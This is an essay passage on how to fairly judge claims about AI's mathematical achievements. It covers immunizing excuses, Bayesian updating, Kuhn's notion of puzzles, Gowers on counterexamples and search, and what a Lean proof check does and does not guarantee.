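We can ask two things of anyone who revises a claim after a surprise. First, they should either admit that the old claim was wrong or name something that the new version rules out and that nobody has checked yet. Second, they should apply the new standard to old cases, including human work and the AI failures they used to count as evidence. Someone who says "I was wrong that AI could not solve open problems, but I still think it cannot build theories" passes easily. Someone who says "I never meant problems like that one" has to tell us which problems they did mean. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue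 is tempted by this excuse in the middle of a proof, and says that honesty forbids secret changes of position in sentences beginning "I meant".

A chapter of Boudry's thesis, based on a paper with the philosopher Johan Braeckman, classifies the ways people fail this kind of test. Boudry and Braeckman call an argument brought in from outside a belief system an "immunizing strategy" if it makes the system more or less invulnerable to evidence or reasoning. If the protection is part of the belief system itself, they call it an epistemic defence mechanism. A conspiracy theory has one, because clever conspirators would plant evidence against their own existence.

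Boudry also warns that there is often no clear point at which ordinary adjustments become immunizing ones. An adjustment may look respectable at first. A series of excuses, each made after a new result and none leading to a prediction, is therefore much better evidence of evasion than any single reply.

### The same test in numbers

Probability makes these ideas more exact and also covers claims that evidence can weaken but not strictly refute. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that AI can only recombine known methods. If that is true, the critic gives AI a 5% chance of resolving a famous conjecture within a year, since known methods might be enough. If it is false, the critic gives AI a 40% chance.

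Before the year begins, the critic should expect a proof with probability 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. Only 4 of those 12 percentage points come from the case where the claim is true, so if a proof arrives, the critic's belief in the claim should drop from 80% to 4/12, or 33%. The probability of no proof is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.76 + 0.12 = 88%, so after a year without one, the critic's belief should rise from 80% to 76/88, or 86%.

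| Within the year | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Critic's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves the conjecture | 5% | 40% | 1/8 | 33% |
| AI does not prove it | 95% | 60% | about 1.6 | 86% |

The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second. It measures how strongly the observation favours the claim, whatever the critic believed beforehand. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is irrelevant.

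A 12% chance of ending at 33% confidence and an 88% chance of ending at 86% average out to 80%, which is where the critic began. The average always equals the starting confidence, so one result can make the critic more confident only if the other would make the critic less confident. Adler's mistake, in these terms, was to count every case as support for his theory when each case was about as likely whether the theory was true or false.

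Suppose the proof arrives and the critic says, "That conjecture was easier than we thought. AI had a 40% chance of proving it whether or not I am right." The likelihood ratio becomes 1, so belief that the critic is right seems to stay at 80%. But then the chance of no proof was also the same either way, at 60%, so the years in which AI failed to prove the conjecture were not evidence for the critic's view either.

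A critic who starts at 50% and updates on the numbers in the table becomes more confident with each year that passes without a proof. Each year multiplies the odds by about 1.58, so three years raise them from 1 to 1 to about 4 to 1, or 80%. If the critic then says that the proof was likely all along, those three years cannot also count as support, and the critic has to go back to 50%.

Reading the proof is a better defence. Suppose the critic had split the 40% chance of a proof if the claim is false into a 30% chance of a proof by known methods and a 10% chance of a proof with a new one, and had done so in advance. If the claim is true, a proof can only use known methods. When specialists read the proof and find nothing new in it, the critic compares 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 with 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and belief in the claim ends at 40% instead of 33%. If they had found a new method, belief would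 have fallen to zero. The critic gains a little support from the content of the proof because that content could have refuted the claim.

A very confident critic can still respond to evidence. One who starts at 99% and uses the numbers in the table will still be at 93% after one proof, which could look like stubbornness, but three independent proofs bring the critic down to 16%. A critic who sees each success and then assigns it a ratio of 1 will stay at 99% no matter how many there are.

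### Replies to AI proofs

"It was in the training data" can mean at least three things. In May 2026, a commenter on Slashdot, a technology news forum, wrote that even a statistical model can get lucky "if everything was already in the training data". If this means that somebody had already written down the proof, we can look for it. Finding the proof in an old paper would confirm the charge, and a thorough search that found nothing would count against it.

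It might instead mean that the ideas already existed. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's argument relies crucially on ideas traceable, "at least in retrospect", to three groups of earlier mathematicians. Their claim is about a particular proof, and they name the mathematicians. It also gives some support to critics who think AI recombines known methods, although nearly every human proof relies on earlier ideas too.

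The weakest form of the reply is that the training data implied the result. This is true of every theorem provable from the usual axioms, because the axioms are in the data. It would still be true if AI invented a new branch of mathematics, so we cannot use it to judge whether AI is creative.

A more interesting reply is that an expert with a hint would have found the proof. If a few words would put a specialist on the right track, then most of what the machine did was routine by expert standards. But a critic who has read the proof can choose exactly the hint that makes it easy to find. If the hint can be any length, it can contain the whole proof, and then anyone could find any proof.

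Liam Price's Erdős problem shows that a short hint can remove much of a problem's difficulty. According to Physics World, human mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro took a different route. An expert told not to start from probability might well have solved the problem in an afternoon, but nobody had suggested that in 60 years, and choosing the other route was apparently the hard part.

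A critic could turn this reply into a test. Before anyone outside the company sees a new proof, the critic sets a maximum length for a hint. A neutral mathematician then reads the proof and writes the hint, and specialists who have not seen the proof get a month to prove the result with it. If most of them succeed, the critic has a point that the result was close to existing knowledge, and if hardly any do, the critic was wrong.

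A cruder version is that the problem must have been easy all along. Sometimes we can check this against what experts said beforehand. vzocca reports in *A Discovery by Accident?* that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten on 16 April 2026. Bloom was partly answering people who had concluded from earlier AI successes that Erdős problems were trivial and that nobody had tried them. OpenAI announced its disproof 34 days later. Anyone who then called the problem easy would have to explain why it had looked so hard in April.

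"That was never real mathematics" is the dismissal most like monster-barring, and dates help in judging it too. After the Riemann proof came out, De Toffoli and Duede published their demand that a proof be something people can share and understand. The timing makes them look a little like Delta, but their idea is older. DeMillo and Lipton first made a similar argument, that proof is a social process, in 1979 with the computer scientist Alan Perlis, while opposing attempts to prove computer programs correct. Bessis took up Thurston's version in April 2026, months before the largest AI results.

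The opposing definition, Hilbert's formal one, is also about a century old. Nesterov uses it to argue about AI, and the Riemann proof in Lean satisfies it. Neither side invented its definition to deal with AI, so the fairer question is whether people apply their definition consistently. A mathematician who rejects the Riemann proof because nobody understands it should have had similar doubts about any human theorem that rests on calculations or case lists nobody can take in. Some mathematicians did have such doubts, and for them, rejecting the Riemann proof is not monster-barring.

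A critic who dismisses a result by ranking it below another kind of result has also said in advance what would be more impressive. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University says that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is not nearly as big a deal as a proof would have been, and mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". His comparison implies that a proof of some other major conjecture would deserve more weight.

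Collas takes almost the opposite approach. Collas was finishing an essay when OpenAI announced its ten August results, and remarks that the news "fitted the argument without altering it". Popper would have been suspicious of an argument that fitted new evidence so well. The news fits because Collas states at the start that "understanding" will mean human understanding throughout, so by definition a machine cannot produce it alone. Collas also considers whether machines will one day choose which definitions are worth making, and says that conceding this "costs the argument nothing".

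This is a candid view about what mathematics is for, and it does not depend on the news, so the August results cannot support it. Collas separately claimed in August 2026 that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making. That is a claim about capability, and a single good example would refute it.

### Subtracting whatever AI can do

The most complete defence of a dismissal is to define real mathematics as whatever machines cannot do. Nothing a machine does can then count as real mathematics. Alpha's perfect definition protected Euler's formula in the same way, by requiring every polyhedron to satisfy it.

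Guo's subtraction rule for scoring papers is meant to decide how much credit a person should get, though it may look like the same trick. According to Guo, what remains after the subtraction includes choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result. Guo applies the same baseline to every paper because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether an author secretly used AI. This makes sense for a department deciding whom to hire, because every candidate has the tools and the department wants to know what each one can add.

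*Rethinking Publication* (2026) proposed a similar scheme in April. It puts a paper in Category A if the best automated system could have reached the paper's formulation of the problem, given the problem statement and the earlier literature. A Category A paper is still valid knowledge and can be published, but it earns no special certificate as a human contribution. Category B is for work that needed a person at stages that current systems handle poorly. The scheme explicitly grades human thinking and uses the machines only as a benchmark.

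The remainder is misleading if someone reads it as a measurement of AI. Suppose a paper has ten equally valuable parts, and the tools could reproduce three last year and eight this year. The human share falls from seven parts to two. In both years a critic could truthfully say that AI can do none of what remains, but only because we defined the remainder as the parts AI can't do. The evidence about AI is the rise from three parts to eight, which the subtraction discards.

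Guo avoids this mistake. Guo's direct assessment of AI uses a different kind of evidence, including a table of seven things the tools do well, from constructing counterexamples to formal checking. Guo also compares two tests of abstract reasoning. In figures cited in August 2026, selected leading systems scored roughly 90–93% on the static ARC-AGI-2, above the reported human average of about 66%. Systems of the same class scored only about 8–30 on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, where the human baseline is 100. Guo takes the contrast as a reason not to confuse high benchmark scores with general understanding. That interpretation may or may not be right, but higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 would weaken it.

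Subtraction has a practical weakness even as a rule for crediting humans. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which is about AI-assisted research in information theory, points out that contributions may depend on one another. A person might simplify a problem so that a machine can prove a lemma, which might then let the person complete the proof. Subtracting the lemma removes the basis for the person's later steps, and subtracting the simplification removes the lemma. The paper therefore recommends explaining what the humans and the machines each did, without giving percentages.

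### The promoters' versions

People who expect great things of AI have replies that work in the same way, such as "the next model will do it". When the next model fails, the phrase refers to the one after that. A promoter who treats every success as proof of progress and every failure as a delay is doing what Adler did, and the arithmetic is the same as for the critic. If an AI proof of a conjecture would make the promoter more confident, a year without one has to make the promoter less confident. By contrast, the claim "a model will prove this conjecture by the end of June" can be tested, because we will know by July whether it was true.

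Another reply to a failure is that the user wrote a poor prompt, chose the wrong model or did not let it run for long enough. This is often true, because results depend on all three. But the reply can become circular, like the reasoning Boudry describes among believers in magic. When a ritual fails, they conclude that it was performed wrongly, and their only sign of a proper performance is that the ritual works. A promoter can avoid this circle by choosing the model, prompt and running time before the attempt.

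Boudry also retells a story about a water diviner who, when asked why the success rate left out failures, explained that the powers were obviously not working on those occasions. The same question applies to an AI company that announces the problems its model solved without saying how many it tried. The Slashdot commenter asked it about the unit distance result, and Collas asked how many attempts lay behind OpenAI's ten August successes. A correct proof is still correct after a thousand failures, but we need the number of failures to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem, which is what many promoters want to talk about.

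Both camps use a trick that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, whom Boudry cites, named after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey, open land that is hard to defend, stands for a strong claim, and the motte, a tower to retreat to under attack, stands for a weaker one. A promoter says that AI has overtaken mathematicians. When a critic mentions the questions that mathematicians thought of and AI did not, the promoter says only that AI has proved some important theorems, but later goes back to saying that mathematicians are obsolete. A critic can likewise call AI mathematics worthless and, when challenged, say only that some AI proofs are very hard to read. In both cases the weaker claim is true, but it does not support the stronger one.

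Finally, each side can explain the other's views as self-interest. Popper noticed that his Marxist friends attributed disbelief to class interest and his Freudian friends to repression, so every objection became further evidence for their theories. Similarly, a promoter can say that mathematicians criticise AI because they fear for their jobs, and a critic can say that companies praise it because they are selling it, though both are probably right about some people.

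In *AI and Mathematics*, Juhász writes that mathematicians, "me included", fear for their jobs, and that many recent statements reflect this fear. Juhász then answers the arguments in those statements instead of using the motive to dismiss them. Guo is equally careful with AI companies' announcements, advising that they be read partly as business communication. Guo would judge their mathematics only after separating the theorem, the proof, its origins and any independent checks from the publicity.

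## What separates a puzzle from a research problem?

People who say that AI is "only solving puzzles" imply that other mathematical work is more valuable. To test the claim, we need a way to tell which problems are puzzles before AI solves them. Without one, "puzzle" can come to mean any problem that AI has solved.

### Kuhn's definition

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "puzzle" a specific meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called the everyday work of an established field "normal science". The field's members share a paradigm, a set of model achievements that they learned from and still imitate, and they work mostly on problems the paradigm suggests. Kuhn thought these problems resembled jigsaws and crosswords in two ways.

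One difference is that a puzzle is sure to have a solution. Kuhn imagines a jigsaw with pieces picked at random from two different boxes. Probably nobody could finish it, so it can't test anyone's skill and isn't really a puzzle. Curing cancer and designing a lasting peace are often not puzzles either, because they may have no solution. Whether a problem is a puzzle doesn't depend on how much its answer matters.

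For Kuhn, a puzzle must also have rules that limit what counts as a solution. A child could scatter jigsaw pieces on a plain background and make a better picture than the one on the box, but that wouldn't solve the jigsaw. Kuhn's scientific example is the moon, whose observed motion people repeatedly failed to derive from Newton's laws in the eighteenth century. Some suggested changing the law of gravity at short distances, but that would have replaced the puzzle with a new one. In 1750, one of them worked out how to derive the motion from the original laws.

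Kuhn wrote that many of the greatest scientists had devoted their whole careers to puzzles, and that a specialised field usually "offers nothing else to do", so he did not mean the word as an insult. If AI only solves puzzles in this sense, it is doing what most researchers do most of the time, and anyone who dismisses its results for that reason has to dismiss most human results too.

Kuhn was writing about natural science, so his definition needs some care in mathematics. Even the most revolutionary proofs follow the rules of logic, so the useful question is whether anyone had good reason to expect known methods to work. Kuhn also noticed that scientists can usually predict the outcome of a normal research problem, but not how they will reach it. The Riemann hypothesis fit this pattern because most mathematicians already believed it, whereas the unit distance conjecture did not, because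 most expected the opposite of what was found. In this respect, a surprising counterexample is less like a puzzle than a proof of what everybody believed is, although critics often rank counterexamples below proofs.

### Competitions, lemmas and research

Olympiad problems are puzzles by Kuhn's definition. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares competition mathematics to chess. The syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of old problems to train on.

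Research differs from this, according to Liu. A problem may have no solution, or none that published methods can reach. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A technique that worked on one problem often fails on the next. Proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and one false lemma invalidates everything that depends on it. It is also hard to tell along the way whether a partial result is useful. The literature contains errors and omits failed attempts, so it is a poor guide to how mathematicians found their proofs.

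But the same question can be a puzzle to some people and a research problem to others. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems that the online database listed as open. One of them, number 397, turned out to have been a question in the 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. The people who set that test knew that a student could solve it in a few hours, but the people looking at the database in 2026 did not. Whether a problem is a puzzle therefore depends partly on what people know about it, so we have to say whose knowledge we mean and when.

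For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose problems that fall between puzzles and open research problems. They took ten questions that had come up in their own research, solved each one, and kept the answers off the internet while AI systems attempted the questions. Most of the questions are lemmas, small steps towards bigger theorems, and each has a human proof of about five pages or less. As with a puzzle, anyone attempting one knows that a fairly short answer exists.

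Abouzaid and colleagues divide research into three parts: choosing questions that will shape a field, developing new theories and definitions, and answering the chosen questions with rigorous proofs. Their experiment tests only the last part, which they call the easiest to specify and measure. They illustrate the others with the original Poincaré conjecture. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it in the early 2000s, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that describes how such objects change.

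The example also shows why the last part deserves respect. Perelman answered someone else's question, largely within a framework others had built, and Abouzaid and colleagues still call the proof "a stunning achievement". A critic who gives an AI proof no weight because people supplied the question and the framework should explain why Perelman deserves so much credit. The critic could reply that Perelman also added important new ideas, but would then need to check whether the AI proof did too.

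### The older quarrel about puzzles

Mathematicians were calling each other's problems puzzles long before AI could solve any. Around 2000, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguished mathematicians whose main aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. To find out which group you belong to, he suggests asking whether you solve problems in order to understand mathematics better or try to understand mathematics in order to solve more problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both descriptions, but few agree with both equally.

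Gowers was defending combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, against colleagues in more theoretical fields who saw it as a collection of unrelated questions. His main example concerns Ramsey numbers. Suppose any two guests at a party are either acquaintances or strangers. The Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a group of k who all know each other or k who are all strangers. R(3) is 6. For larger k, Gowers gives lower and upper bounds of roughly 2^(k/2) and 4^k, which put R(20) between a thousand and a trillion.

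Gowers had spent many months trying to replace the 4 in the upper bound with any smaller number. He felt "almost embarrassed" to admit it, because many mathematicians would see the question as more of a puzzle than a serious problem. He valued it because he could explain why the existing methods fail. The proof of the upper bound looks at small neighbourhoods of a few guests and ignores the rest. A better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole party at once, and nobody had a model for one. He therefore thought a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique". Four mathematicians proved such a bound in 2023, and they needed a new method to do it.

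This is a useful way to judge a problem in advance, because Gowers could explain what the known tools lacked without knowing what the solution would be.

The lower bound shows that a new idea can be very short. Paul Erdős proved it in a few lines by tossing a coin for each pair of guests to decide whether they know each other. If there are only about 2^(k/2) guests, the average number of uniform groups of size k is less than one, so at least one arrangement must have none. Gowers says the proof is famous because people learned from it to use probability throughout combinatorics, not because it was difficult or settled an old question. A five-page limit like the one in First Proof therefore does not rule out a major new idea, though it makes a large theory unlikely.

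The software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, divides mathematics into puzzle-solving and idea-generating. Goedecke argues that ideas are easy to produce but hard to judge, and illustrates this by inventing the "Goedecke set", the natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime, and asking why anyone should care about it. One way to judge a concept is by whether it helps answer questions that people had already failed to answer without it. On this view, hard puzzles test ideas, and they also let outsiders see who is good at mathematics.

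Goedecke uses "puzzle" more broadly than Kuhn does. Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove, is a puzzle for Goedecke because somebody had already stated it. Kuhn would also require an assurance that accepted methods could solve it. Gowers's colleagues used the word for an isolated question whose answer would teach us little about anything else. It is easy to show that AI solves puzzles in Goedecke's sense, but readers who have another sense in mind may conclude that the problems were routine or trivial.

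### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

By August 2026, AI's most famous results seemed to be counterexamples. AI had disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and constructed a non-sofic group. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. If models were good only at finding counterexamples, that would be a good reason to think they had solved a special kind of problem.

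That month, Gowers examined this theory in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He asked what a counterexample is, and found that the logical form of a statement does not tell us. To see why, compare two theorems, which have the same pattern when written out carefully:

- Ivan Vinogradov's theorem: there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, there are three primes that add up to n.
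- Efim Gluskin's theorem: there is a constant c above zero such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces at least cn apart.

Both statements begin with "there is", continue with "for every" and end with another "there are". Logically, Vinogradov found an example of a number N with a certain property. But nobody would call his theorem an example, because the hard part was showing that an arbitrary large odd n is the sum of three primes, and N was almost a by-product of that proof.

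Gluskin's 1981 result concerns distances between normed spaces. A normed space is a space with a rule for measuring lengths, and the rule is fixed by the shape of the unit ball, the set of points at distance at most 1 from the centre. In three dimensions, the unit ball could be an ordinary ball, a cube or an octahedron. The distance between two normed spaces measures how much the best linear map from one to the other distorts lengths. If that map stretches some vectors up to three times as much as others, the distance is 3.

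A theorem of Fritz John says that every n-dimensional normed space can be mapped onto Euclidean space with a distortion of at most √n. Going through Euclidean space therefore takes any such space to any other with a distortion of at most √n × √n = n. The obvious pairs, such as the spaces whose unit balls are the cube and the octahedron, need a distortion of only about √n. Gluskin built unit balls from randomly chosen points and showed that two of the resulting spaces are very likely to need a distortion of at least cn, where c is a positive constant. It is easy to make both spaces n-dimensional but hard to find two that differ so much, so Gluskin's theorem is an example in any normal sense of the word.

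People's expectations matter too. Gowers says we tend to call an object a counterexample when it disproves something we had good reason to believe. He doubts that many experts strongly believed that every group was sofic, so he would call OpenAI's group the first example of a non-sofic group. OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample to a conjecture.

Gowers also points out that looking for objects is part of almost all mathematics. Someone who wants to prove that every object of one type has a certain property may first look for an intermediate property that implies it. To prove that no continuous deformation can turn a doughnut's surface into a sphere, one looks for a quantity that deformation never changes and that differs between the two. If a machine could solve a problem well simply because the problem involved finding something, it would also be good at proving general theorems.

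### Searching and pruning

Gowers offers a different explanation for the pattern. Language models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts, which should make them good at problems where the best plan is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. People don't have time to follow every idea, so they need a sense of which ones to give up on early. Gowers calls this sense a "nose".

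He lists eight ways to look for an example and judges that four of them suit the machines best. These are trying standard examples, choosing an object at random, choosing a generic one, and building one step by step to meet a list of easy conditions. Other methods depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress. One is to try to prove that no such example exists and learn from where the proof fails.

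An invented example shows how the two strengths might trade off. Suppose that a proof needs several correct choices in a row, with ten plausible options each time. An expert can reject eight of the ten at a glance, while a machine can reject none but works a million times faster. For a proof with d choices, the machine has 10^d paths to explore and the expert has 2^d, so the machine has 5^d times as many. The machine finishes first if the proof needs up to eight choices, where it has about 390,000 times as many paths, but the expert finishes first from nine choices on, where the ratio is nearly 2 million.

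If the machine learns to reject just five of the ten options, it stays ahead of the expert up to 15 choices. It can therefore solve much deeper problems while still having worse judgement than the expert, so success on a hard problem does not prove that a model's judgement is as good as a mathematician's. For the same reason, the limit might go unnoticed until people try problems just beyond it, as Gowers suspects.

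Gowers's evidence was suggestive but limited. Experts often told him that an AI solution had amazed them, but after looking more closely they decided that a suitable colleague could have found it with a small hint. In his own conversations with ChatGPT, responses would describe a problem as reduced to a much narrower question, but after five such claimed reductions there was no obvious progress. Gowers also thought training might not fix this, because published proofs omit the wrong turns and so teach a model little about which directions to avoid.

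He proposed testing older models shielded from much of the literature, so that they could not copy a deep idea from a paper. If they failed mainly on problems that need heavy pruning, his explanation would gain support. He thought models would probably acquire a nose quite soon.

### What the later results change

The theory that models are mainly good at counterexamples did not last long. The Clay Mathematics Institute states the Riemann hypothesis in one sentence: all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the primes are spread out, and its zeros are the inputs where it equals 0. These inputs are points in a plane, and all the points in that plane with real part 1/2 form the "critical line".

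Mathematicians had long known that every non-obvious zero lies less than 1/2 from this line. OpenAI's weaker October result reduces that limit to 3/8, as Aaronson notes, and the November proof reduces it to 0. Both results cover infinitely many zeros, so no single example could prove them. As with Vinogradov's theorem, the proof has to work for an arbitrary case, here by showing where any given zero must be. VP ≠ VNP is also a general theorem, because it rules out every fast way of computing the permanent by additions and multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked the October proof of the 3/8 limit.

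Many of the big results since August still depend on finding an object, such as the fluid flow that blows up or the exotic four-dimensional sphere. Models may therefore still be better at this kind of problem, but they can clearly solve other kinds too. The Riemann proof is also harder to explain as a lucky choice of problem, because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a comment in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says one could previously wonder whether AI was picking off famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

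The proof's implications for Gowers's own explanation are less clear. In a note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how many solutions certain equations can have in a finite number system. His method constructs a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

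Stepanov thus proved something about all the solutions by finding one good polynomial, which is the overlap Gowers warned about. The method had no obvious version for ordinary whole numbers, because nothing there corresponds to the repeated zeros. Alpöge says the new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of "theta lifts", an existing tool for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long when studying the primes up to X, or about a thousand steps for the primes up to a million.

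In Alpöge's account, both the person and the model narrowed down which approaches to pursue. Alpöge had Claude try to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right full-scale version of that setting. From then on, Alpöge says, Claude "began to leave me in awe" and was far ahead near the end. So a person helped choose the general direction, where a mistake matters most, and the model made later choices that surprised an expert. Alpöge works for Anthropic and took part in the work, but the account gives the human a substantial share of the credit, and it is some evidence that the model can judge which directions are promising.

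The 17 million lines of code don't settle the matter, because a proof's length doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it. A record of the abandoned attempts would be much better evidence. If the model tried thousands of approaches for each one that worked, Gowers's explanation would look right, even for the Riemann hypothesis, but if it tried only a few dozen, the explanation would look doubtful.

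### A checklist to use in advance

These distinctions can be turned into four questions about a problem:

1. Is a solution assured? Someone may already have one, as the setters of an exam do.
2. Are the methods known? Specialists should name the techniques they expect to work, or explain why the existing ones fail.
3. Was the question given? If so, we should record who asked it.
4. Will the answer need new concepts?

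We can answer the first three before anyone solves the problem. Specialists can only forecast the answer to the last, but they should write their forecast down, with reasons like those Gowers gave for the Ramsey problem. They can then compare it with the proof, instead of deciding afterwards that the problem must have been easy or the solution profound.

The sixth question is an example of the First Proof lemma in the table. Suppose each point of a network has a number, and the squared differences across all the connections are added up. A group of points is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers are, the connections inside the group contribute at most a fraction ε of the total. The question is whether every network has an ε-light group containing at least a fraction cε of its points, where c is a positive constant that is the same for every network and every ε.

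| Problem | Solution assured? | Methods known? | Question given? | New concepts needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problem | Yes, the setters have one | Yes, they are on a fixed syllabus | Yes, by the setters | No |
| First Proof lemma on networks | Yes, in about five pages or less | Known to the person who set it, but not published | Yes, by a researcher who needed the answer | Probably not, though a short proof can contain a new idea |
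| Unit distance conjecture | No, and most experts expected the opposite answer | They existed, but in a different field | Yes, by Erdős in 1946 | No new theory, but an unexpected link to algebraic number theory |
| Riemann hypothesis | No, although most experts believed it | No, the method for the simpler version did not carry over | Yes, by Riemann in 1859 | Not yet clear |

By Kuhn's definition, the olympiad problem is a puzzle, and the lemma is close to one. The unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were not puzzles when AI solved them, because nobody could promise that known methods would work. An existing theory turned out to be enough for the unit distance conjecture, but that doesn't necessarily make it a puzzle in hindsight, since *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* itself treats choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection as forms of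 creativity.

The checklist can also be used to test claims made by promoters of AI. Anyone who cited the olympiad medals as proof that AI could do research was relying on problems marked "yes" in each of the first three columns and "no" in the last.

### Choosing questions and building theories

People asked all four questions, as the third column shows, and this is where the dismissal is strongest. A critic can accept that AI solves problems far harder than puzzles in Kuhn's sense and still say that it neither decides what is worth asking nor builds the theories that make new questions possible. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* made the point about theories in August, describing current systems as strong at searching and recombining ideas but weak at building "any deep and sustained new theory".

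This objection can be tested, but its two halves need different evidence. There is little evidence so far about how well AI chooses questions, because developers mostly tell their systems which problem to work on. We would expect a lack of famous questions posed by AI if models were bad at choosing questions, but also if hardly anyone had asked them to choose, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1.

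Models choose small questions whenever they decide which lemma to try next. Gowers found ChatGPT's choices unimpressive in August, and Alpöge was amazed by Claude's in November. But Abouzaid and colleagues mean larger questions that guide and shape a field. It can take decades to find out whether a question has done that, whether a human or a model posed it.

There is more evidence about theory-building, because some problems were supposed to be impossible to solve without it. Goedecke's explanation of why puzzles matter assumes that solving a great one typically takes new ideas. The 25 Fields medallists assumed nearly the same thing when they wrote that whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem, so AI's proof of it counts against either this assumption or the objection.

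Which of them must be rejected depends on whether the proof contains substantial new concepts that came from the model, which nobody knows yet. As Kevin Buzzard says, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

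## Are the AI proofs correct, and can people understand them?

In his remark, Buzzard assumes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A proof can be correct without showing anyone why the theorem is true, so the complaints that AI proofs are wrong and that nobody can read them need separate tests.

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which grew out of a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, offers a way to separate the question of whether a proof is correct from whether people understand it. The essay starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises that goal each time it proves inadequate. Someone has to generate a proof, but someone also has to verify it, since mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody may understand a verified proof, so someone must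 write it up clearly, and other mathematicians must digest it and use it in their own work. The last and slowest step is for the result to enter the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI systems can now generate a proof and have a computer verify it without anyone understanding it. In August, Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human could explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

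### What a Lean check guarantees

A Lean proof can still mislead people if the theorem in the code is not the one they care about, or if the checking program has made a mistake. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Buzzard suggests asking four questions about AI-written code: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles (Lean can process all of it without errors), whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

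Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice the mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem and couldn't.

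A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The theorem would then be true whatever it claimed about n, and Lean would certify a very short proof of it.

This is harder to rule out for some theorems than for others. The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state in Lean because Mathlib already contains the zeta function. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully. He writes that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. That is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem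 false, but it is weaker than having an expert read the definitions.

A Lean check also covers only the Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem is still proved, but no computer has checked the written argument that people would study to learn why it holds.

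### Could the checker be wrong?

A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects every Lean proof. A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a proof of a contradiction, and since any statement follows from a contradiction, Lean could then certify anything.

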